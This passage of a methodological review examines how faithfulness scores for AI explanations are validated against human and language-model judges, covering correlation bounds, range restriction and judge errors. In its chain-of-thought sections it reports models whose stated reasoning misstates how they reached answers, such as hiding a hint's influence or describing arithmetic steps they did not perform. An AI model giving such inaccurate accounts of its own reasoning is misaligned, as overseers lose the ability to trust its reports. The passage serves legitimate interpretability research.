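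The paper gives human ratings of 10.0, 7.24 and 3.30 for three examples, which the judges rated 9.55, 6.90 and 2.15. The order is the same, but two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. A reader who sees only the main text could easily believe that people had confirmed the score on 100 explanations. The study provides little evidence on whether language models can stand in for people, and none on the separate question of whether either can recognise faithfulness.

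### The capital of Chad

The explanation rated lowest among the three examples may have been true. The prompt tells the model to answer from the information provided and states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra. Asked whether the capital is named Canberra, the model answers "No". Bhatia and colleagues summarise the explanation as appealing to real-world geography instead of the statement in the prompt. They take this as a sign of low faithfulness to how the model decided. The judges gave the explanation an average rating of 2.15.

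But the model may have said no because of real-world geography. Chad's capital is N'Djamena, so a model that relied on this memorised fact would answer "No", and one that used the renaming would answer "Yes". The explanation describes a bad reason for the answer, but we should expect a bad reason because the answer was wrong.

Models often fall back on memory in this way. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. Across 47,299 prompts, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time on average. The rate depended heavily on the model and the wording, so the average is not an estimate for the Chad prompt, but it makes the low-rated explanation plausible.

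In the later version, Bhatia and colleagues also attribute errors like this to associations from training that override the prompt, and they list counterfactual statements among the typical triggers. By DST's own theory, then, an explanation based on real-world geography should receive a high faithfulness rating.

The model could also have said "No" for another reason, such as a general tendency to give that answer. Lepori and colleagues guard against this by asking about both names and counting the pair as correct only if both answers are right. Rejecting "Canberra" and accepting "N'Djamena" would make the explanation from geography much more likely, while rejecting both names would make a bias towards "No" more likely.

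Lepori and colleagues also tested their explanation of such errors by intervening inside the model. They propose that a model fails when information from "Chad" reaches the words of the question before the model has finished updating its representation of "Chad" with the renaming. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell when they blocked other words from receiving information from the cue sentence and rose when they blocked irrelevant sentences instead. Both interventions had these effects only in about the first half of the model's layers, as the explanation predicts. These results concern whole sets of questions, so they do not establish the cause of one answer about Chad. But they are evidence about what the model computes, which Bhatia and colleagues' judges did not have.

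### Agreement with the chain of thought

Bhatia and colleagues treat the correlation of 0.8942 with the model's chain of thought as direct validation. A Pearson correlation requires two lists of numbers, and they do not explain how they converted the explanations and the chains of thought into numbers. They call the result a "semantic correlation", which suggests that they measured similarity in meaning.

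Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful. *C2-Faith* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, biased inputs could change a model's answer but not its stated reasoning.

The chain of thought is not independent of the judges' ratings either. Under the rubric, judges who received one had to lower their rating if the explanation contradicted it. Bhatia and colleagues warn the judges that a chain of thought is "not infallible ground truth", but they don't apply the same caution when they use it to validate the score.

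### The damaged explanations

For the last piece of evidence, Bhatia and colleagues changed a good explanation of the forest example in three ways, each meant to lower one component of the score. If they calculated F with the published formula, it had to fall whenever E or A fell and the other stayed the same. The test can therefore reveal an error in the calculation, but it cannot show that E and A measure faithfulness.

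The calculation appears to have a problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, A contributes either 0 or 5 points, so an explanation with A = 1 cannot score below 5, however poor its evidence. All three damaged explanations scored below 5, so the formula implies that A was 0 for each of them. E then follows from the score.

| What the change was meant to degrade | Damaged explanation, in short | Score out of 10 | A implied by the formula | E implied by the formula |
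|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | The model focused on the word "automobile" | 3.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with truth | The model did not make an error | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance to verbalisation | Tree trunks are not typically found in cars | 4.35 | 0 | 0.87 |

The change meant to degrade only the evidence must therefore have removed all of the agreement with the truth, while leaving E at 0.67. This is odd, because the damaged explanation still correctly states that the model made an error. The change meant to degrade agreement with the truth must also have reduced E to zero, although the explanation still mentions the trunk and the automobile part. The third change was meant to degrade a component that is not in the formula.

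A score with three components could give these results, and Bhatia and colleagues refer to relevance to verbalisation as a component when they describe the validation. But then the score they tested would not be F as they define it, and it would be unclear which of the two had the correlation of 0.9245. Whichever score they tested, the results do not show that each component of F responds separately to the kind of damage it is meant to detect.

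### What the agreement does support

Bhatia and colleagues write that the score captures "what a panel of expert models perceives as explanation faithfulness", which is a more modest claim than their later conclusion that the score is valid. The modest claim is fair for explanations like those in the sample. Someone who wanted to know how such judges would rank thousands of similar explanations could probably use the score and save most of the cost of running the judges.

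F may even be a better measure of faithfulness than the ratings that Bhatia and colleagues used to validate it. Gradient saliency is an imperfect guide to what influences an answer, since it reflects only the effect of very small changes, but it is computed from the explained model. Suppose an answer depended on a word that no reader would suspect. An explanation that cited the word would score higher on E, but a judge would probably rate it lower. The correlation would then fall because E reflected an influence that the judges could not see. Agreement with the judges is therefore a poor test of E, the part of F that most plausibly measures faithfulness.

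These problems also don't show that DST's explanations are false. The method draws on the model's internal states, and its explanations may be more faithful than those of simpler methods, but a correlation with the judges' ratings can't establish that.

### The later version

In a later version, Bhatia and colleagues describe DST differently. It now converts the model's internal state at each layer into words, selects the strongest concepts, and alters parts of the input to estimate how much each concept supports the others. In the first version, they interpreted errors using an analogy with fast and slow thinking, but they now describe the model's internal state as drifting towards familiar associations.

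They also measure faithfulness differently, using a judge's rating directly. The new rubric gives up to four points for citing the relevant parts of the prompt, four for "mechanistic plausibility" and two for being specific and free of contradictions. To count as faithful, an explanation must, among other things, describe a mechanism that "plausibly accounts for" the output. Although the judge is told that faithfulness is not about writing a persuasive story, 40% of the rating depends on whether the mechanism is plausible.

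This rubric may favour some methods because of the form of their explanations. A method that only highlights influential words describes no mechanism, so it is unlikely to earn the four points for plausibility, even if it highlights exactly the right words. On a second benchmark, four such methods averaged between 0.19 and 0.41 across two Gemma models, while DST averaged 0.66 on the smaller model and 0.79 on the larger one. Some of that gap could reflect a real difference in faithfulness, but we can't tell from the ratings how much comes from the advantage of describing a causal mechanism.

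Bhatia and colleagues write that the judge now also receives the correct answer to the question, although the prompt they print has places only for the question, the model's answer and the explanation. The correct answer helps a judge reject an explanation that treats a wrong answer as right, but it doesn't help the judge decide between two explanations of the same error. In the Chad example, it would show that the model should have answered "Yes" but not why it answered "No".

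The correlation of 0.9245 remains in the appendix as validation. But if the measure is itself a judge's rating, its correlation with other judges' ratings mainly shows that judges give similar ratings.

The later version does contain evidence that doesn't depend on judges. Bhatia and colleagues calculate how strongly the model's internal state aligns with concepts that fit the context, compared with concepts that fit the competing interpretation. At the final layer, this measure correlates at −0.863 with the rate of wrong answers. A strong correlation there is unsurprising, because the model predicts the next word directly from its final internal state. An equally strong correlation at an earlier layer would be more informative, and changing the state there to see whether the answer changed would be more informative still.

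Bhatia and colleagues are also more cautious in this version. They warn that DST's concept maps are compelling enough to create an "interpretability illusion", and that users should treat them as evidence that needs corroboration, not as a record of the model's reasoning. They add that a language-model judge's ratings may not fully capture what people look for in an explanation.

The figures in the main table are the same in both versions, including DST's average faithfulness of 0.71, but the descriptions of the method and the scoring have changed. The 0.71 is a combination of gradient saliency and agreement with the truth in the first version, and a judge's rating in the later one. Anyone who cites the figure needs to find out which description applies.

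## What a correlation with ratings can and cannot establish

Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between DST's score and the judges' ratings. Whether this is evidence about faithfulness depends on a second correlation, between those ratings and what the model actually computes. Even when both are known, the correlation between DST's score and faithfulness can still fall anywhere in a range that is often wide.

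### The range that two correlations allow

Let r₁ be the correlation between a score and the ratings, and r₂ the correlation between the ratings and the truth, meaning how faithful each explanation really is. Put all three on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then splits into a part that the ratings predict and a remainder, *u*, that has no correlation with them. The truth splits in the same way, with remainder *v*:

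score = r₁ × ratings + √(1 − r₁²) × u

truth = r₂ × ratings + √(1 − r₂²) × v

Multiplying the two lines and averaging over all explanations gives

r(score, truth) = r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] × r(u, v)

The correlation between the remainders can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation between score and truth lies within

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If a score correlates 0.92 with the judges' ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.5 with the truth, the score's correlation with the truth could be anything from about 0.12 to 0.80 (0.92 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.5²))). If the ratings' correlation with the truth is below about 0.39, the score's correlation with it could be zero.

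| Ratings and truth | Score and truth, if score and ratings correlate 0.92 | Score and truth, if score and ratings correlate 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.10 to 0.65 | −0.47 to 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 to 0.80 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 to 0.92 | −0.02 to 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.32 to 0.94 |

The right-hand column is more typical, since the best agreement with people that Paulo and colleagues found for any of their scores was about 0.70. At that level, the score may not correlate positively with the truth even if the ratings correlate 0.7 with it.

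The middle of the range, r₁r₂, is the best estimate only if the two remainders are unrelated. A score that includes a measurement from inside the model, such as gradient saliency, may track the truth in ways that the ratings miss, in which case the real correlation is higher. The real correlation could be lower for a score that also rises when an explanation leaves out awkward details.

The larger difficulty is that researchers rarely know r₂. To estimate it, they need some measure of the truth, and if they have one, they can test the score against it directly and skip the ratings.

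### Two measures with a shared cause

Suppose a score and the ratings from a panel of judges each correlate 0.96 with plausibility and have nothing else in common. They then correlate 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 with each other. If plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated in this set of explanations, neither the score nor the ratings carry any information about faithfulness. But two measures that likewise shared only a 0.96 correlation with faithfulness would also correlate 0.92 with each other, so we cannot determine from the 0.92 whether the measures track plausibility or faithfulness. Adding judges doesn't help if they all respond to plausibility, because averaging cancels only the errors they don't share.

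For explanations of features, a plausible shared cause is that some features are clearer than others. Evidence comes from intruder detection, the test that uses no explanation. Across 105 features, Paulo and Belrose found that people's accuracy at spotting the intruder had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores, which are meant to grade explanations, and 0.48 with detection scores. Intruder accuracy therefore predicts about 59% of the variation in fuzzing scores.

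Clear features are easier to explain well, so fuzzing scores can rise with a feature's clarity without fuzzing being broken. But people's ratings of explanations should also rise with clarity. A correlation between fuzzing scores and ratings across many features could therefore come mostly from clarity, even if neither measure is much good at telling a right explanation of a given feature from a wrong one. Researchers could test this by writing several explanations for each feature, some of them wrong, and checking whether the explanations with the highest fuzzing scores are also the ones raters prefer.

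### What the human comparisons tested

Researchers have checked these scores against human judgment since the scores were introduced. In its 2023 project on GPT-2's neurons, OpenAI paid contractors to evaluate explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher simulation scores, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). OpenAI worried that an explainer might pass information to the scorer in a form that people could not understand. Human preference is good evidence about that concern because the concern is about what readers can understand. Atkinson and Feucht add that the simulation score was a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how the output changes. That comparison bears more directly on faithfulness than human preference does.

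A year later, Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings on 81 explanations and 700 excerpts. The three scores already described had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.59 to 0.69. Two scores that take less compute had much lower correlations, 0.34 for surprisal scoring and 0.32 for embedding scoring. With 81 explanations, the 95% interval around fuzzing's 0.69 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so its lead over detection may be due to chance, but its lead over surprisal and embedding scoring probably isn't.

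The agreement is higher for intruder detection. In the 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose reported that people found the intruder 65% of the time over 56 features, where guessing would give 20%. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.85. In the version published in 2026, which has 105 features, the figures were similar, at 64% and 0.83.

Each question put to these people had a right answer, taken from the recorded activations, so their scores depend less on opinion than ratings do. Using people as the standard also makes sense in this study, because Paulo and Belrose define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the excerpts that activate it from those that do not. Under that definition, a language model's score is valid to the extent that it matches people's. No such definition is available for faithfulness, which concerns the model being interpreted,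 not the people interpreting it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.85. The human participants were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the test. On 40 features that both tried, their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, but Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and only 0.69 with the other's. That gap may be noise, because each feature in the comparison had just three to five questions. The four stronger language models also agreed more closely with one another (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84). That could mean that the models share tendencies that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier, since they were based on 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models' scores on 100.

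*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) validated a more ambitious kind of explanation, which describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output when amplified, and how the two connect. In the paper's illustration, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to lead from cats to affectionate language. A language-model judge rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5 after seeing text that activates the feature and the results of interventions on it, which is far more evidence than Bhatia and colleagues' judges saw.

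Two of the researchers then rated 40 features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the judge's, and 0.865 with each other. The judge agreed with one of them on 38 features, and with the other on 37, about whether the explanation deserved at least a 4. Liu and colleagues conclude in their appendix that the score agrees with human judgments of "plausibility". They use the looser word "quality" in the main text, but they don't present the agreement as evidence of faithfulness in either place.

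Their restraint is justified because the judge was meant to rate support from evidence, while the people rated plausibility. Under the judge's instructions, a connection that is plausible but weakly grounded in the evidence should get a 3, and one that representative evidence supports should get a 4 or a 5. The high correlation may mean that the plausible connections were also the well-supported ones, or that the judge was rating plausibility instead.

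Other researchers draw stronger conclusions from less evidence. In *C²R* (2026), which proposes a method for training better SAEs, three annotators repeated the language model's part of the evaluation on 30 features. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74, which the paper describes as "confirming its suitability as a proxy evaluator". A match rate this high is easy to reach if most of the excerpts are inactive and both the annotators and the model label them that way. If the correlation is across the 30 features, its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. Because the annotators did the same task as GPT-5-mini, the result supports using the model in place of people for that task, but it doesn't show what the task measures.

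### From one benchmark to the next

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often validate a new score against an existing one. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) did this in *CE-Bench* for a benchmark that needs no language model for scoring. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. For each pair, the benchmark finds the feature whose average activation differs most between the two stories, and the feature whose activation on the pair is furthest from its average over all pairs. The basic score for an SAE is the sum of these two differences, after rescaling.

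The abstract reports a Spearman correlation of over 70% with SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. The results table gives 0.5536 for the basic score and 0.7081 for a version that subtracts a penalty based on each SAE's sparsity (how many features are active at once). Gulko and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty and kept the one that agreed best with SAEBench. They chose the weight and reported the agreement on the same 48 SAEs, so 0.7081 is probably somewhat optimistic. They have another 45 SAEs, but no SAEBench scores to check those against. A third figure, 70.12%, is easy to confuse with the correlations, but it is the share of pairs of SAEs that the basic score puts in the same order as SAEBench, for which guessing gives 50%.

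The penalty may also explain some of the agreement. If sparser SAEs tend to do better on SAEBench, any score that includes sparsity will agree with SAEBench more, even if the stories reveal nothing about the features.

The SAEBench interpretability scores that Gulko and colleagues call "ground truth" measure a language model's accuracy at a detection task. The evidence that detection scores agree with human ratings comes from studies like Paulo and colleagues', which found a correlation of 0.59. If that correlation and the one between CE-Bench and SAEBench applied to the same items, the bound would put CE-Bench's correlation with human ratings anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. But one compares single explanations and the other compares whole SAEs, so the bound gives no guarantee.

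Each measure in the chain also leaves out something the previous one captured. Human raters judged whether particular explanations fitted particular excerpts. Detection keeps the explanations but replaces the raters' judgment with a yes-or-no prediction. SAEBench averages these predictions over 1,000 features, so its result no longer concerns any single explanation. CE-Bench uses no explanations, and its result for each pair of stories depends on the most responsive features. A high CE-Bench score may still help in choosing an SAE, but it is not evidence that a given feature's explanation is right.

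Agreement between two metrics may not carry over to another setting either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulation score to SAEs for image models and ran a new user study instead of relying on the earlier human comparisons for text. They found that the established metrics for these SAEs, including sparsity, correlated neither with one another nor with the adapted score. The result of validating a new metric against one of them therefore depends on which one is used.

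### The range of the sample

A correlation depends on how varied the sample is. If a score has a straight-line relation to ratings with equal scatter throughout, and a study's sample has *k* times the usual standard deviation of scores, the usual correlation *r* becomes

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

If a score's correlation with ratings is 0.70, the same score's correlation falls to 0.44 in a sample with half the usual spread and rises to 0.83 in a sample with one and a half times the usual spread. Statisticians call the drop in the narrower sample range restriction.

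Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores. This was sensible because it tested the judge on bad explanations as well as good ones, but it probably raised the correlation. Their figures for different pass marks imply that at least 159 of their 250 features scored exactly 4, so scores in a typical sample would be much less spread out. When a second language model rated the eligible explanations from all 250 features, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.649 with the first judge's. The two models had the same evidence and instructions, but they agreed less than the judge and the humans had on the selected 40 features. The smaller spread is a likely reason.

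In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read explanations of SAE features in a medical search system and predicted whether the features would be active on 30 passages. Their averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activations and were right on 27 of the passages. This is a good test because it compares the explanations with what the model did rather than with anyone's opinion of them. But the features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the experts saw no low-scoring ones. The result supports the top-scoring explanations, but it can't show that the score separates good explanations from bad ones. Top-ranked explanations may not be reliable in other settings either, since Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident explanations of neurons.

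The excerpts can have a restricted range too. *Beyond Top Activations* points out that in earlier human studies, people rated explanations only against the inputs that activate a neuron most.

### Across methods and within features

Suppose researchers pool explanations from two methods, half from each. The first method's explanations average 8 out of 10 on both the score and the ratings, and the second's average 3 on both. Within each method, the score and the ratings are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The pooled correlation is 6.25 / 7.25, or about 0.86. Researchers could use the average score to tell which method is rated higher, but the score wouldn't help them choose between two explanations from the same method.

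Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the general formula, which applies to any data that fall into groups:

r = r_w √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) + r_b η₁η₂

Here r_b is the correlation between the groups' averages, and r_w is the correlation that remains after subtracting each group's average from its members' values. η₁² and η₂² are the shares of each measure's variation due to differences between groups. In the example, r_b is 1, r_w is 0 and both shares are 0.86.

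Chen uses the formula to analyse the simulation score, a correlation that pools tokens from strongly activating and random sequences. Because of this pooling, a scorer can do fairly well by identifying the strongly activating sequences, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. Chen tested this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's project. A predictor given each sequence's true average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, scored 0.288 on average. GPT-4's token-by-token predictions, made from the explanations, averaged 0.160. No real scorer has access to the true averages, so 0.288 is an upper limit for sequence-level guessing and not a fair comparison for GPT-4. Still, a score of 0.2 on such data need not reflect any ability to tell which tokens matter.

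A correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are overall. One commercial model that Chen tested gave higher simulation scores on ready-made snippets than on ordinary text for 44 of 49 features, yet the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732. Two sets of scores can therefore rank features similarly even if one set is too high for nearly every feature. Chen adds that published rankings of features have not been shown to be wrong.

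Which correlation matters depends on what the score is for. Someone comparing two explainers needs scores that agree with ratings across methods, while someone deciding whether to trust the explanation of one feature needs scores that agree with ratings across rival explanations of that feature. A study with only one explanation per feature cannot measure the second kind of agreement.

### A faithfulness measure that tracked accuracy

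A valid measure should agree with other measures of the same thing. It should also be distinguishable from measures of different things, a property called discriminant validity. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Bentham, Stringham and Marasović tested the discriminant validity of a faithfulness measure that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023.

The measure is the share of multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues argued that if the answer stays the same, the model did not need the written reasoning, so there is no strong reason to think the reasoning is faithful. They had more direct tests, such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, but they compared model sizes using the simpler measure because it predicted the results of those tests well and needed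 less computing. They found that a model with 13 billion parameters was more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison with three families of open models on the same eight benchmarks. Some of the smallest models looked very unfaithful, largely because they favoured certain answer letters whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected measure tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74, a correlation of about 0.86. They concluded that researchers should be wary of using changes in the answer to measure faithfulness.

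Simple arithmetic explains part of the link. A model that is right on 90% of questions both with and without reasoning must give the same answer on at least 80% of them, however it reasons. The correction strengthens the link, as three imaginary models with four answer options show:

| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
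| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Always answers "A" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the answer options are reordered, a model that knows the answer follows it to its new letter, so its unfaithfulness score is divided by a small number. The most accurate model gets the highest score, regardless of the content of its reasoning. The R² of 0.74 with accuracy is therefore strong evidence against the corrected measure. It is weaker evidence against the original measure, which had an R² with accuracy of only 0.025. But the original is confounded by a preference for particular letters, since it gives a model that always answers "A" the worst possible score.

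Accuracy and faithfulness could really be related. A capable model may need written reasoning less, and Bentham and colleagues suggest that such models may hold the information from the steps in their parameters. But they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful. They propose testing for a link by editing the model's internal knowledge behind each written step and checking whether this disturbs the answer more than random edits do. Comparing models of equal accuracy would be an easier first step. In Sun's later experiments, training on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not reliably improve the others, which suggests that the problem is not confined to this measure.

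Anyone who validates a score with ratings can run the same check by correlating the score with whether the answer was correct, how long the explanation is and how clear the feature is. If the score correlates with one of these as strongly as it does with the ratings, that property may account for the agreement, and they need to rule that out before treating the agreement as evidence of faithfulness.

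### Correlation as a first filter

Ratings are still useful, because interventions are too expensive to run on millions of explanations. Paulo and colleagues recommend using the cheapest scores to broadly separate good explanations from bad ones, so that researchers can refine the bad ones. They estimate that embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 features, compared with $676 for fuzzing.

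The benefit of such a filter depends on the correlation r between scores and ratings. If both are roughly normally distributed, the top 10% of explanations by score have an average rating about 1.75 × r standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.2 standard deviations for fuzzing, where r is 0.69, and about 0.6 for embedding scoring, where r is 0.32. The gain from embedding scoring is modest, but the method takes little compute.

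A low correlation with ratings can also rule out a bad score. If ratings correlate 0.9 with the truth, a score that correlates only 0.3 with the ratings cannot correlate more than 0.69 with the truth. This works only when the ratings are good. If they correlate 0.5 with the truth, the same score could still correlate up to 0.98 with it, and dropping the score because of its low correlation with the ratings might be a mistake.

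Filtering features by fuzzing score can discard the ones a later causal test is meant to find. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and scores for how well an explanation accounts for the effects of an intervention. The two scores belonged to different explanations of the same features, so this doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores are worse causal explanations. But someone who ran causal tests only on features with high fuzzing scores would miss many whose effects are easy to explain, like the one that pushes Gemma towards words about reputation. A simple precaution is to run the causal test on a random sample of the rejected explanations as well, and count how many pass.

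## Whether language-model judges reward explanations that sound right

Agreement with a language-model judge is evidence of faithfulness only if the judge can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Most judges are given a question, an answer and an explanation, which is rarely enough to check whether the explanation is true of the model. It is enough to check some other things about the explanation, but judges often get even those wrong.

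### What a judge can know from the text

Haiku explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it didn't compute the sum that way. If a second model did carry the 1 and gave the same answer and explanation, a judge that reads only the text would have to rate the two explanations alike, apart from random variation, even though only the second is true. A more capable judge couldn't tell them apart either, because the text is identical.

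General knowledge about models helps a judge a little. If only 30% of models that describe carrying actually carry, a judge with that information can treat every such explanation as 30% likely to be true. Its estimates would be right on average, and it could reasonably rate explanations of arithmetic below the kinds of explanation that models usually get right, but it still couldn't tell which models carry.

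A careful reader can also reject some explanations outright, for example one that credits the answer to a word that isn't in the question.

A judge could rate the two models' explanations differently if it received measurements from inside the models, such as the result of altering the last-digit path, which would differ between them. But the measurement has to be relevant to the claim being judged. For example, excerpts that activate a feature can refute a description of what activates it, but not a description of what it does to the output.

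If a claim is specific enough, a program can compare it with the measurement without a judge. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a model's parts from a store of measured statistics. A program checks whether the figures and labels quoted in an answer match the stored ones, and the system's accuracy on this check was above 94%. The check does not cover whether the statistics support the rest of the answer.

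### Reading tasks that judges get wrong

A reader can tell from the text of a chain of thought whether it says the model used a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", that pointed to a different answer from the one they had first chosen. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge decided whether the chain of thought clearly stated that the hint had influenced the choice. The researchers labelled 100 of these chains by hand and compared two judges' decisions with their labels. The counts below are derived from the percentages they report.

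| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% | 84% |
| Admissions found, out of 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 84 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 36% | 80% | – |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 |

An accuracy of 80% is lower than the 84% a judge would have scored by always answering "no" without reading the chains, since only 16 of them admitted the influence. GPT-4o beat that 84% baseline by three points. Both judges missed most of the admissions. GPT-4o's 80% precision is also uncertain because it answered "yes" only five times.

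GPT-4o was the more accurate judge but gave the worse estimate of the overall rate. People found admissions in 16% of the chains, gpt-oss-20b in 14% and GPT-4o in 5%. gpt-oss-20b came close because its false alarms nearly cancelled out its misses. A judge can therefore get the average about right while misjudging most individual explanations, and the reverse can also happen.

Zaman and Srivastava were mainly interested in chains that do not admit the influence, so missed admissions were the greater threat to their argument. They repeated their analysis using only chains that contained no wording from the hint, and the trends held. This check is a good safeguard for their purpose, but it would not protect someone who used gpt-oss-20b to select chains that admit the influence, because nearly two-thirds of the chains selected would not admit it.

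Even a judge that read the chain perfectly would establish only what it mentions. Zaman and Srivastava also tested chains by making the model unlearn one written step at a time. Among the Llama 3.2 3B chains that omitted the hint and that they could test this way, more than half contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. A judge that marks such a chain as unfaithful because it omits the hint may be overlooking steps that the model relies on.

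*C2-Faith* tests judges on errors that the researchers planted, so the right answer is known. It starts from 450 solutions to maths problems, and human annotators had approved every step of each solution. A language model then rewrote one step in each so that it looked plausible but did not follow. The judges saw the earlier steps and decided whether the next one followed from them.

| Judge | Planted errors caught | Correct steps wrongly rejected |
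|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek caught the most errors partly because it rejected so much. When the judges read whole solutions, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered ones, but also in 40% to 55% of the correct ones. Testing a judge only on bad explanations would miss these false alarms.

The judges also overrated the completeness of solutions with missing steps. They gave an average rating of about 3 out of 4 even when 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution had been removed. The reference ratings were lower, and came from GPT-4.1 when it was given the full solution and the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges, so it rated incomplete reasoning lower when it had this extra information. This is direct evidence that a judge's ratings depend on its information as well as its ability,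 although the reference ratings are themselves a model's judgments.

Planted errors test whether a judge can follow an argument, but not whether it can recognise a logical explanation that is untrue of the model, like Haiku's. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It labels over 1,000 chains of thought from four models by whether each reflects the model's decision process, and compares eleven methods, including judges, for detecting those that don't. According to *C2-Faith*, however, the labels come from people. Unless those people had evidence from inside the model, a judge could match their labels by applying the same ideas about what unfaithful reasoning looks like.

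### Three classifiers and three faithfulness rates

The wording of the judge's question can matter as much as the choice of judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to classify 10,276 chains of thought in which one of 12 open models had changed its answer to match a hint. The simplest method searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second added a vote by three language models on the chains that the search had not caught. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer or had only come up in passing.

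The overall faithfulness rates were 74.4% for the word search, 82.6% for the panel and 69.7% for Sonnet. The word-search figure is less certain than the others because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies a rate of about 82%. This discrepancy does not affect the gap between the panel and Sonnet.

That gap was largest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of these chains as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%, with a kappa of only 0.06. Kappa could hardly have been higher with such different totals, and the disagreement was not random. Sonnet rejected all but two of the 56 chains that the panel method counted as unfaithful, but it also rejected many that the panel method accepted.

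A difference in strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because each method accepted chains that the other rejected. For hints in the question's metadata, Sonnet accepted 297 chains that the panel method had rejected and rejected 151 that the panel method had accepted.

The choice of method also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the panel method to third under Sonnet. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67, which many validation studies would present as good agreement.

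Young does not claim that any of the three is correct, and recommends reporting a range across several methods. That is sensible when the methods measure the same property, but here they measure different ones, because a chain can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. A range from 70% to 83% therefore reflects partly uncertainty about one property and partly the difference between two. Publishing the judge's full prompt would help readers separate these two sources of variation.

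### Ratings of explanations

When the judge rates quality on a scale, there is often no right answer to check it against, and researchers compare it with people instead. Chouman and colleagues did this for their system's explanations of an image model. People, Claude Opus and GPT-5.1 rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including these four:

| Quality | People | Claude Opus | GPT-5.1 |
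|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.03 | 4.74 | 3.94 |
| Correctness | 4.05 | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.01 | 4.46 | 4.77 |
| Coherence | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.94 |

Chouman and colleagues attribute the judges' higher ratings to a known preference for fluent, well-structured text. This fits Claude's ratings, which were higher than people's on every quality. But GPT-5.1 rated the explanations much higher than people did on how they read, and slightly lower on whether they were right. So, at least on average, it did not rate explanations as faithful just because they read well.

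We can't tell from the averages which judge was best. GPT-5.1's average of 3.94 is close to the human average of 4.03, but two sets of ratings can have the same average and disagree about every explanation. The human ratings are also a poor standard, because the nine people agreed on faithfulness little more than they would by chance. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.008, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

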